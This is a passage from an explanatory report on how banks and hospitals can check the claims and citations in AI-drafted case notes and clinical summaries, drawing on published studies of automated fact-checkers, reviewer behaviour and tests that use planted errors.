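| A1: the registry lists Chen as manager | Exact comparison with the manager field |
| B2: the deposits total $131,600 | Recalculation from the 14 rows |
| C2: the wire equals 97% of the cash | Recalculation, then rounding |
| E1: the search found no match | Comparison of the names and lists with the search log |
| F1: Marlow told the bank that it imports textiles | A model reads the customer file |
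| F2: the cash does not fit that business | Checks on the premises; a person judges the inference |

*FinGround* accepts a recalculated figure if it is within 0.5% of the figure in the text. That allows for rounding in company reports, but it is too loose for a bank total. A note that gave Marlow's deposits as $132,000 would pass, although the figure is $400 too high. The bank should require exact totals and allow rounding only where the note shows a rounded figure.

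The check needs a model when the claim and the source can use different wording. An exact comparison would not match "fabric wholesaler" with "sells textiles". Counting shared words would also be misleading, because "the customer expects no cash deposits" and "the customer expects cash deposits" differ by only one word but have opposite meanings.

*Dossier fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* describes a system in which a language model turns a claim into a database query without access to the patient's records. The database runs the query, and a doctor who can't read the query can still scan the rows it returns. At a bank, this design would keep customer data away from an outside model, though the query could still select the wrong rows.

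When *FinGround* finds no evidence either way, it labels the claim "unverifiable", much as *VeriFin* withholds its verdict.

### A false total with genuine transactions

The false $50,000 total in OpenAI's example, which cites genuine deposits, shows why valid identifiers aren't enough. The case has four transactions, all on the same day:

| Identifier | Time | Transaction | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
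| TXN-001 | 09:20 | Cash deposit | $9,200 |
| TXN-002 | 11:05 | Cash deposit | $9,500 |
| TXN-003 | 13:40 | Cash deposit | $9,800 |
| TXN-004 | 16:10 | Wire abroad | $28,200 |

Fixed code looks for at least three cash deposits on one day, each of at least $9,000 but less than $10,000, followed by a wire later that day worth at least 90% of their total. Here the deposits total $28,500, and the wire is 98.9% of that. The agent copies the results into separate fields, and a validator reruns the code to check them.

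| Change to the agent's finding on the deposits | Identifier check | Recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass |
| Total changed to $50,000 | Pass | Fail |
| Identifiers replaced with TXN-999 | Fail | Fail |
| TXN-003 left out, count changed to 2 and total to $18,700 | Pass | Fail |

The result in the last row follows from OpenAI's code, although OpenAI's tests don't include this case. The two remaining deposits add up to $18,700, so a check of the arithmetic alone would pass. But the validator rejects the finding because it requires the exact set of deposits that the fixed code selected.

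However, the validator uses the same selection rule as the agent's tool, so it misses any deposit the rule wrongly excludes. If the customer had also deposited $8,900 in cash that day, both would exclude it because it is under $9,000. The validator would then approve $28,500 as the total, although the customer had deposited $37,400. A bank needs an independent definition of the total to catch this, as with Marlow's reversed deposit.

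### The draft that nobody recalculates

The validator reads only the structured fields. The agent also writes a summary and an explanation of each finding in prose, and is instructed not to introduce other amounts in the explanations. If it wrote "$50,000" in an explanation anyway, the analysis would still pass.

The gap is wider in the draft SAR narrative, which a second agent writes. Code checks that this agent received results from the required tools, that the case number is right, that the cited transactions exist in the case, and that the disclaimer mentions review by a qualified human. It doesn't compare any sentence with the transactions. A narrative that reported $50,000 in cash and cited the three genuine deposits would pass, even though the same error would have made the analysis fail.

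The citations are also in a list separate from the narrative, and the code requires only one citation. A three-page narrative could pass with a single valid citation and no evidence for any other claim. OpenAI acknowledges that a qualified reviewer must still confirm that each claim in the narrative has support.

A bank can narrow this gap by splitting the draft into claims and running all the checks on them. Code can compare every amount, date and name with the approved findings, and a model can check the rest. Filling in the numbers from typed fields would leave less to check.

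### Running the checks again after an edit

OpenAI's example handles revisions to the analysis more strictly. A reviewer rejects the first version because information is missing, and the code blocks drafting. The revised version adds that the draft must describe the source of the customer's money as unverified. This version goes through the validator again, becomes revision 2 and needs a new approval. The code allows drafting only if the latest entry in the review history approves the current revision. The original rejection stays in the history.

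The same rule should apply when a person edits the note, because an edit can leave a sentence with a citation that no longer supports it. An investigator might shorten "an amount equal to 97% of the cash deposited" to "97% of the cash deposited", which brings back the ambiguity that the longer wording removed. They might also add a detail from a phone call with the branch to a sentence that cites a record, and the detail would then appear to come from that record.

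Software can avoid rechecking the whole note after every small edit by storing a hash of each claim together with its citations and clearing the verdict when either changes. It should also clear the verdict on any claim that depends on the changed one. For example, if someone corrects the wire amount, the 97% figure and the summary at the top of the note need checking again.

### How well FinGround finds unsupported financial claims

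The main test of *FinGround* used 4,847 claims from 1,200 answers to financial questions, written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Three finance experts labelled the claims. *FinGround*'s small model, trained on GPT-4o's labels, found 90.2% of the unsupported claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Its F1 was 91.4%, compared with 76.7% for FActScore, which treats all claims alike.

The designers then asked three experts to label 200 examples without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The experts agreed with GPT-4o in 94.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.87 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The small model's F1 against the experts' labels was 90.8%. The experts and GPT-4o disagreed mostly over hedged wording, figures that a company had later restated, and unstated time periods.

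The small model had similar difficulties:

| Type of mistake | Most common causes |
|---|---|
| Missed an unsupported claim | A wrong value close to the right one (38%); several linked values, of which the search found only some (29%); an unstated time period (19%) |
| Flagged a supported claim | Hedged wording (52%); both the original and the restated figure in the evidence (31%) |

Near misses are the most worrying errors for a bank. On 50 claims with a false value within 5% of the true one, the model caught only 71.4%. If the agent wrote that Marlow wired $126,000 instead of $128,000, a model might accept the wrong amount, while an exact comparison would reject it. A model should therefore never be the only check on an amount that code can read.

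*FinGround* can also rewrite the claims it rejects, but 4.1% of the rewritten claims contained new errors. Of the answers where it rewrote three or more claims, 14.3% had a new error, though the sample was small. It can also be set to remove rejected claims instead. In a case note, leaving the sentence in place and flagging it would be safer, so that the reviewer can see what the agent tried to claim.

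In a four-week pilot, 24 analysts used the system for 1,847 queries about company filings. They reported 27 unsupported claims that it had missed, and 56% of these involved calculations whose inputs were outside the passages it had retrieved. The system may also have missed others that the analysts didn't notice. The analysts most valued explanations that showed the conflict, such as $4.2 billion in the source and $4.8 billion in the answer. A flag in a case note should likewise show both values.

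The designers warn that "supported" means only that a claim agrees with the retrieved source. The source itself can be wrong.

### How VeriFact checks clinical notes

Hospitals have a similar problem to banks, because a language model may summarise a long patient record that no reader has time to search. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested an automatic check on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Each patient had one summary written by a clinician and one by Llama 3.1 70B.

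The system splits each summary into claims and does the same with the patient's record, which it stores as a searchable collection of facts. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts with details such as the date and the type of note. Llama 3.1 70B then chooses one of three verdicts and explains it:

- *Supported* means that the record fully confirms the claim.
- *Not supported* means that the record contradicts the claim or confirms only part of it.
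- *Not addressed* means that the record doesn't mention it.

For comparison, three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, and the majority verdict became the reference. When all three disagreed, other clinicians chose the label. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that speed, checking a note with 40 claims would take one person more than an hour and a half. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements and adds results from newer models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

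| AI-written summaries | Single claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFact's best agreement with the reference | 88.8% | 92.7% |
| Agreement between clinicians | 88.5% | 84.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that the system checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison is not quite fair, because a clinician would also agree more often with a majority verdict than with individual colleagues, especially since each clinician has one of the three votes.

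High agreement also doesn't show that the system finds most errors. The records supported most statements in the AI-written summaries, so a checker that approved everything would agree with the reference most of the time.

The clinicians themselves often disagreed about errors. On individual claims that at least one of them had marked as not supported, agreement was only 34.0%, little better than chance. Selecting claims this way lowers the figure, because it includes every case in which one clinician disagreed with the other two. But a bank should expect its own experts to disagree about some flags, and it needs a way to settle those disagreements before it can measure a checker's accuracy.

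With the two negative verdicts combined, one version of the system agreed with the reference on 72.1% of claims when it retrieved 5 facts and 89.3% when it retrieved 50. A checker given too little of the file will report that support is missing when it is there. For a case note, it makes sense to check the cited records first and then search the rest of the file. If the support turns up elsewhere, the claim is sound and only the citation needs correcting.

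VeriFact was less accurate at distinguishing the two negative verdicts, and often returned "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". The difference affects what a bank's reviewer does next, because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while a claim the file doesn't mention may be an invention or something the investigator knows but hasn't recorded.

The system caught an error in a summary which stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The patient had been intubated, but the record gave a procedure as the reason. A case note that says "Marlow kept its deposits under $10,000 to avoid a report" could contain the same kind of error, with a real event and an invented reason.

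Splitting sentences caused other errors. One summary listed several tests, including an ultrasound of the heart, and then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The system turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes. In Marlow's note, "searches of sanctions lists and court records found nothing on Chen or Orient Weave" could become the claim that a search of court records found nothing on Orient Weave, although the agent never ran that search.

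The system did worse on text by clinicians, who knew things that weren't in the available records. With the negative verdicts combined, its best agreement on single claims was 79.2%, compared with 89.3% for AI-written text. Chung and colleagues expect human edits to an AI draft to lower agreement in the same way. A bank can therefore expect more flags after an investigator edits a note, many of which will mean the investigator needs to add a source.

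### Checking for missing facts

VeriFact checks only what is in the text, so a summary that left out the main diagnosis could still get a perfect score. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a way to test for omissions. Clinicians first list the key facts a summary should contain, and several language models then vote on whether each fact is there. The models' verdicts agreed with those of a seven-physician panel with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert.

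A bank could write a similar list for each type of alert. For cash deposits, it might include the customer's stated business, all of its accounts, the destination of outgoing money and any innocent explanation in the file. The bank has to write the list before the agent writes the note, or the list will tend to contain only what the agent found. The list will still leave out facts that nobody expected, and missing one of them can lead to a wrong decision.

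### Why half the flags can be false alarms

Suppose a note has 40 claims, of which 2 are unsupported. A checker finds 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, rates not far from *FinGround*'s. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Supported claims | 1.9 | 36.1 | 38 |
| Total | 3.7 | 36.3 | 40 |

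Only 1.8 of the 3.7 flags (49%) mark claims that are actually unsupported. The checker is still useful because the reviewer can find 90% of the unsupported claims by looking at fewer than four claims instead of 40. The chance that an unflagged claim is unsupported falls from 5% to about 0.6%. But if the checker misses each unsupported claim independently, 19% of such notes will still contain at least one that it didn't flag.

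In general, if p is the share of claims that are unsupported, r the share of those that the checker finds, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags:

share of flags that are real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The result depends heavily on p:

| Unsupported claims | Flags per 40 claims | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8 | 82% |
| 5% | 3.7 | 49% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 15% |

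The flags therefore become less reliable as the agent improves, even if the checker stays the same. At a 1% error rate, more than five in six flags are false, and a reviewer could easily start dismissing them without looking. *FinGround*'s precision of 92.7% wouldn't carry over to a good case note because its test answers contained many more errors. In those answers, 28.4% of the computed claims were wrong.

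Checking claims with code wherever possible reduces false alarms. Suppose code correctly settles 30 of the 40 claims, and both unsupported claims are among the 10 that go to the model. On average, the model still flags 1.8 of the 2 unsupported claims but only 0.4 supported ones, so 82% of its flags are correct.

A bank can't take the 90% and 5% from a published test, since its records and its agent's mistakes will differ from those in the test. It can estimate both rates by planting errors that resemble the agent's real mistakes. The resemblance matters because a checker that catches every invented transaction number may still miss a wire amount that is wrong by $2,000.

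## How human reviewers verify a cited note

Automatic flags show a reviewer where to look first, but the reviewer still has to open the evidence and decide whether the note is sound. In most published studies, people rarely open the evidence.

### How often people open citations

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of people using Google. When a results page included an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, they clicked one of the summary's cited sources in 1% of visits.

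Most of those people had no reason to check. The 12 students in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) did, because they were asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The instructions didn't mention references. Students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but even there the hover rate was about 22% and the click rate about 12%. Their average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the systems.

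In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The chatbot's answers came with no citations, one or five. The researchers counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it, which displayed the web address. Even by this generous measure, participants checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Of those who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

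Bank reviewers are paid to check citations, so these rates probably understate how often they do. A bank can measure this by logging which citations each reviewer opens before approving a note. The log won't show whether the reviewer read the record, but an approval with no citations opened is a clear warning that the reviewer may not have checked the evidence.

### Trust in answers with bad citations

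Ding and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some participants saw random citations, which were links taken from other people's questions. The paper reports that even these raised trust, but its regression suggests that the effect was small. Having a citation added 0.39 points, and 0.27 was subtracted if the citation was random, for a net gain of about 0.13. When participants checked the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than uncited ones.

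*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found a stronger effect among 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. References increased trust in AI search results by as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The two studies may differ because a link from an unrelated question looks out of place, while an invented reference can look relevant.

A wrong citation in a case note can look right until a reviewer opens the source. For example, the claim about Marlow's wire to Dubai might cite a different wire from the same account.

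Li and Aral also tested coloured highlights that marked how confident the AI was in each passage. Trust fell even when some highlights showed high confidence. They measured trust and not how well people found errors, so the result doesn't show that such labels would help a reviewer.

### Which evidence helps people find errors

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well people find errors. They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles, about 30% of which they had deliberately made wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer in a keyword search, and the third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

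| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer judged correctly | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers found (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Accepting a right answer raises accuracy and acceptance equally, so any gap between them comes from the wrong answers:

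share of wrong answers found = ½ × (1 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.3)

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the groups differed widely in the errors they found. People who read explanations accepted nearly every answer, which was usually the correct decision because most of the answers were right.

At these rates, a reviewer checking a case note with 40 claims, two of them wrong, would need 22 minutes with source paragraphs and find 1.6 of the errors on average. With explanations, the reviewer would need 17 minutes and find 0.8 on average.

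The model in this experiment had instructions to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. The participants were also members of the public, not investigators. However, the researchers excluded articles for which people had barely opened the evidence, so these results describe people who did look at it.

For answers that combined several facts, people who had the full article were significantly more accurate than those who read explanations. They were also more accurate than people who had paragraphs, but that difference was not statistically significant. A reviewer should therefore be able to open the whole customer file when checking a judgment such as F, that Marlow's activity doesn't fit its business.

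Highlighting can also make people less careful. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a model marks the key facts in a question and the matching parts of its own answer. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, with or without the highlights, and had up to two minutes for each:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
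| Wrong answers found | 72% | 55% |

The paper estimates that highlights would still improve overall accuracy on ordinary datasets, where most answers are right. With these figures, accuracy improves once more than about 75% of answers are right. But overall accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, even though wrongly doubting a true claim takes a bank a few minutes and accepting a false one can put an innocent person in a SAR.

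The highlights in *HoT* may have done harm because the model that wrote the answer also chose what to highlight, so they could draw attention to the facts it had used and away from those it had missed. The paragraphs, which did no harm, were taken from the source by a separate search. A case-note display should therefore highlight the source record, using the row identifier or text span saved with the citation, and show enough surrounding text for the reviewer to notice what the agent left out.

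### What the reviewer should see

Clicking a claim should open its evidence beside the note, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. The display needs different parts for different types of claim:

| Part of the display | Example from Marlow's note | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact row or passage, highlighted in the snapshot | The wire record of 20 March | A miscopied amount or date |
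| What the number refers to | Account 4417 only, US dollars, 3 to 19 March | One account reported as all of them |
| Identity evidence | Birth dates of 14 June 1981 and 3 September 1968 | Another David Chen |
| Calculation | The selection rule, 14 deposits, the sum and the excluded $9,400 | A deposit that the bank reversed |
| Missing source | "No source" beside the claim | An invented detail |

The top of the note should also show how many claims have no source, since a reviewer can easily read past a sentence without a link.

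*Traceable Text* (2024) describes two-way links between an AI-written summary and a patient's medical notes. Six participants read the summary first and used the links to look up details, while five started with the notes. Two used links in both directions, mainly to check whether the summary was true. One participant found an error in the original notes. For Marlow, links from the records back to the note would show which deposits no claim cites.

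*FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025), a tool for checking AI-written text, gives a separate verdict for each piece of evidence and labels the type of source. The label would help in a case note because a registry entry and a news article deserve different levels of trust. The tool also shows a model's reason for each verdict. Given the results of Irons and colleagues, it would be safer to hide these reasons until the reviewer has recorded their own verdict.

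### The order of checking

A reviewer who reads the note from top to bottom will meet the agent's conclusion first and may spend the most attention on claims that hardly matter. A better order is:

1. **Claims with no source, and claims that failed an automatic check.** There are usually few of them, and an invented detail is most likely to be here.
2. **Identity links.** If a record is about someone else, there is no point in checking its other details.
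3. **Facts behind the main judgment.** For Marlow, these are the business described in the customer file, the cash deposits and the wire.
4. **Calculations.** The reviewer should read the selection rule before the rows, because correct arithmetic on the wrong deposits still gives a wrong total.
5. **Remaining copied facts.** Code can compare most of these, so the reviewer can check a random sample.
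6. **Records the agent retrieved but didn't cite.** An innocent explanation may be among them.
7. **The agent's reasoning and recommendation.** By now, the reviewer can compare them with an independent view of the evidence.

The reviewer can check all 14 claims in a short note like Marlow's. At 33 seconds each, that would take about eight minutes, although identity links and calculations would take longer than the average claim.

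### When a link fails

A broken link doesn't prove that a claim is false, but the reviewer can't approve the claim until someone has seen the evidence.

| What the reviewer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The live source has gone, but the snapshot opens | Check the claim against the snapshot and record that the source has gone |
| Neither the source nor a snapshot opens | Reject the citation and treat the claim as unsourced |
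| The system refuses access | Ask a colleague with permission to check, and leave the claim open |
| The record opens, but the highlighted text is about something else | Mark the citation as wrong, even if the claim later turns out to be true |

A reviewer who finds another source should add it with their name and the date. Silently replacing the link would hide the agent's mistake, and the bank would lose a chance to learn how often such mistakes happen.

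If nobody can find evidence before the filing deadline, the note should either omit the claim or state that the bank couldn't verify it. The reviewer then has to reconsider any judgment that relied on the claim. Without the customer file, for example, nobody could confirm that Marlow's cash deposits are unusual for its business.

### Time saved and errors found at FNBO

Public accounts of banks' AI agents mostly report time saved. For example, *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by Nasdaq Verafin, describes two agents that the company supplies to First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), the bank in Crosman's article. One helps with enhanced due diligence, the closer review that banks give to higher-risk customers, and the other handles sanctions alerts. The bank reports spending 50% less time on both kinds of work.

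David Dawson, the bank's anti-money-laundering compliance officer, gives a second reason for using the agents. When investigators gathered information by hand from several systems, they began their analysis from different starting points. The agents make those starting points more consistent.

FNBO uses a different tool for fraud cases. Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation* reports that investigations became 35% to 40% faster, saving an average of 11 to 13 minutes per case.

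None of these figures measures how many statements in the write-ups are true. The closest is Dawson's comment in Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce* that, in the bank's quality checks, the agents "identify 100% of cases requiring further review", but this concerns which cases reach a human. An agent could correctly refer Marlow's case for review and still attribute another man's conviction to Marlow's manager.

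The comment also omits the number of cases. If the bank had checked 20 cases that needed review and the agents had identified all 20, their true identification rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%.

According to Nasdaq Verafin (2026), the due-diligence agent gives the human investigator a summary of the reasons for its recommendation, supporting notes and transactions, and suggested next steps. A reviewer needs the supporting records. But the summary of reasons resembles the explanations that made people miss errors in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, so a bank using this kind of output should test whether its reviewers do better when they see the records first.

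Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success now depends more on recognising when not to trust information than on getting it faster. To measure both speed and reliability of review, a bank needs to record research time and review time separately, along with the number of claims checked and errors found. Faster research doesn't help if reviewers spend the saved time correcting the note, as happened with the early drafts that Naik and colleagues tested.

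A count of errors can be misleading. If reviewers find half as many errors as last year, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have become less careful.

### Scorecards that quote the case file

Many banks have a second team that rechecks finished cases and fills in a scorecard of questions about each one. Bretton AI sells agents to financial institutions, and its record of product updates, *The Bretton Ledger*, describes software that drafts the answers. The software reads the case's narrative, findings, transactions and record of the agent's actions, as well as the team's past reviews. It then lists specific problems, each with a quotation from the case, and uses them to answer the questions.

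An earlier version suggested a score without showing where the problems were. The new version is more useful because it quotes the sentences it criticizes, so a reviewer can compare each one with the records in seconds and reject the criticism if it is wrong.

A quotation from the note can't show what the note leaves out, such as an invoice that explains Marlow's wire. A scorecard drafted from past reviews may also omit checks the team never used to make, such as checking birth dates. Bretton AI's announcement gives no figure for how many errors the scorecards find. A short list of problems could also reassure a reviewer in the same way as an explanation.

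Bretton's product also lets banks set different review sampling rates for different outcomes. Cases closed without a SAR should have a high rate, because nobody outside the bank is likely to notice a mistake in them. Users can also hide citations when they export a narrative. That is convenient for the final text of a SAR, but the person who approves the note should always receive the version with citations.

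### How many claims to sample

To estimate how many errors remain after review, a bank can draw a random sample of approved claims and have someone check them thoroughly. Suppose the checker finds no errors in 300 claims. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 correct claims is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

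(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.99%

This is the 95% upper bound. A quick way to estimate it is to divide 3 by the number of claims.

| Claims checked, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

An error rate of 1% sounds low, but a note contains many claims. If errors are independent, the chance that a 40-claim note has at least one is:

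1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

About a third of such notes would contain an error. To show that fewer than 5% do, the bank would need to show an error rate below 0.13% per claim, which means checking about 2,300 claims without finding an error.

Errors often aren't independent. One mistaken identity can make several claims false, and one faulty query can make a count, a total and a percentage all wrong. If errors always came in groups of four, a 1% error rate would affect only about 10% of 40-claim notes, but each of those notes would contain at least four false claims.

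Grouping also affects how the bank should draw the sample. Checking every claim in eight notes covers 320 claims but gives only eight chances to find a fault that affects a whole note. If all eight are clean, up to 31% of notes could still have such a fault. Drawing one claim from each of 300 notes avoids this problem.

A random sample may also include too few of the riskiest claims. Two of Marlow's 14 claims are identity links, so 300 claims from similar notes would include about 43. Finding no errors in those 43 shows only that the error rate for identity links is probably below 7%. The bank should sample identity links separately.

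These bounds assume that the checker notices every error. If the checker finds only 55% of errors, as the students who saw highlights in *HoT* did, the upper bound for 300 clean claims rises from 1.0% to 1.8%. The bank therefore needs to know what share of errors its checkers find.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A bank can measure this by putting known mistakes into test notes and counting how many its reviewers find. The test should cover errors that call for different checks:

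| Planted error | Change to a test copy of Marlow's case | What should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented amount | The note adds a $12,400 cash withdrawal and cites a genuine deposit | The cited row shows no withdrawal |
| Wrong row | The claim about the Dubai wire cites a different wire | The amount and recipient differ |
| Wrong period | The note dates the 14 deposits from 3 to 12 March | Some of the rows have later dates |
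| Namesake | The note gives Marlow's manager the 2017 conviction | The birth dates conflict |
| Missing contrary record | The file contains an invoice from Orient Weave, but the note doesn't mention it | The invoice appears among the uncited records |

The last error is the hardest to test because the note contains no false sentence. The reviewer has to find the invoice and explain why it matters.

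Planted errors also have to look like real ones. Irons and colleagues used the same model to write both the correct answers and the "plausible but incorrect answers". A researcher then edited the incorrect answers to match the format and level of detail of the correct ones, so that participants couldn't spot them by style. A bank can do the same with its own agent and base some of the errors on mistakes that reviewers have already found.

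Errors should be rare in the test. In the published experiments, 30% to 50% of the answers were wrong, and people who see that many errors are likely to stay alert. A bank could plant one error in every ten test notes and mix those notes with ordinary work. Reviewers should know that they are being tested, but not which notes are part of the test.

A reviewer should get credit for catching a planted error only if they identify the false claim and give the right reason. Sending back the whole note as "unclear" doesn't count. The bank should also record how many correct claims the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything will find every planted error.

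Test notes must stay strictly separate from real cases. Invented customers are safest, and the software should block anyone from filing a SAR from a test note. Otherwise a planted conviction could end up in a real person's file.

### What finding nine out of ten proves

If a reviewer finds 9 of 10 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 90%, but ten errors are too few to be sure of that. The usual 95% interval excludes any detection rate at which the chance of finding 9 or more errors, or the chance of finding 9 or fewer, is below 2.5%.

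At the lower end, the reviewer is worse than the result suggests and was lucky to find at least nine:

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 55.5%

At the upper end, the reviewer is better than the result suggests and was unlucky to miss any:

1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 99.7%

The result therefore fits a reviewer who misses almost half of all errors as well as one who misses almost none. A larger test narrows the range:

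| Planted errors found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

An overall rate can hide a serious weakness. If a test has ten errors of each of the five kinds, a reviewer who misses five of the ten namesakes but finds every other error will still score 45 out of 50. The bank should report the rate for each kind separately and use more than ten errors for each of the kinds that could do the most harm.

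The bank also needs many different errors. If ten reviewers all examine the same ten mistakes, the bank has 100 results, but we can learn little from them about how reviewers handle mistakes unlike those ten. If one of the ten confuses two people with the same name and is unusually easy to spot, it could raise every reviewer's score.

The bank can use the same test to compare two displays by randomly assigning half the reviewers to see the agent's explanation beside the evidence and half to see the evidence alone. It can then measure how many minutes the explanation saves and how many errors it causes reviewers to miss.

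## How many errors citations catch in published tests

A bank can test how well its own reviewers work with citations by planting errors in case notes. Until it has done so, it has to rely on published tests. Most of these instead count how often a cited source fails to support its claim, which a reader could discover by opening the source. Few count the errors that remain when every citation looks right.

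### A test on money-laundering alerts

Torres and colleagues ran the test that most resembles writing case notes. For each alert, their software collects a small bundle of five kinds of evidence: policies and descriptions of laundering methods, the customer's profile, the rule behind the alert, the transactions, and similar past cases. Every item has an identifier, a date and an access label. The software filters items by customer, period and permission, then ranks the rest by relevance. Each kind of evidence has a quota, so policy documents can't crowd out the transactions.

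The model must return a recommendation, a confidence level, a rationale with citations, and next steps. It lists supporting evidence in one field and contradicting or missing evidence in another. For Marlow, the first field would hold the deposits and the wire, and the second would hold an invoice from Orient Weave or a note that the file has none. Code then checks that each cited identifier is in the bundle and that amounts and dates match, and sends any failures back to the model for correction.

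The alerts were synthetic. The main dataset has 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions, all sampled from a statistical model of Spar Nord bank's confidential data. A simulator added transactions with known laundering patterns. The researchers also generated the summaries of past cases, so the evidence was tidier than a real case file.

Three baselines used no language model: a simple threshold rule, a model trained on summary statistics, and a model trained on the network of payments. Their F1 scores for choosing which alerts to escalate were 0.29, 0.51 and 0.56. The three versions with a language model scored as follows:

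| Measure | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation F1 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Citation validity | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual faithfulness | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Numerical errors | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Policy errors | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Numerical errors fell by 73% from the first version to the last, and policy errors by 86%. All three versions had to include citations, so these drops don't measure the effect of requiring them. The first version received only a summary of the alert and some transactions. It didn't receive the policy documents, and a claim about policy that doesn't appear in those documents counts as a policy error. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving the model more source material. The researchers didn't test a version with the same evidence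 and no citations, which they would have needed to measure what citations add.

### The gap between valid citations and supported sentences

Citation validity is the share of cited identifiers that exist in the bundle. Evidence support is the share of sentences whose cited evidence contains the names and figures in the sentence. In a rationale with 25 sentences and 50 citations, a citation validity of 0.98 would mean one false identifier, and an evidence support of 0.88 would mean three sentences with inadequate evidence. Code can find the false identifier, but a reviewer who only checks that each link opens will approve the three sentences.

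The paper itself, for example, cites its seventh reference for early work on graph methods against money laundering, but that reference is a real article about satellite imagery and Chinese share prices. The thirteenth reference fits the sentence, so the numbering probably shifted during editing. The citation would pass a validity check even though the article doesn't support the sentence.

Even 0.88 may be too high, because the measure checks only whether names and figures match. "Orient Weave wired $128,000 to Marlow" would pass even though it reverses the direction of the transfer, and so would Statement D. The measure can also be too strict, since a correct sum such as Marlow's total could count as unsupported.

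Counterfactual faithfulness tests whether the cited evidence affected the model's output. The researchers removed an important cited item and ran the model again. The model passed if it stopped citing the item and changed its rationale or recommendation in the expected direction. The best version passed 76% of the time. In Marlow's case, removing the customer file should weaken the judgment that the cash doesn't fit the business. If it doesn't, the model cited the file without relying on it.

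Torres and colleagues don't name their language models, report how uncertain the scores are, or measure how often the system attached evidence about the wrong person.

### Fourteen models on the open web

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested citations in web research reports. The researchers, at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, drew 130 questions from two public benchmarks and had agents search the web and write cited reports. Software then extracted each citation with the sentences it covered and ran three tests. The first checked whether the link opened. In the second, a language model judged whether the page was about the same topic as the claim. In the third, a model judged whether the page supported the claim's specific facts. A claim failed this test if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain.

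| Model | Link works | Relevant | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
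| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
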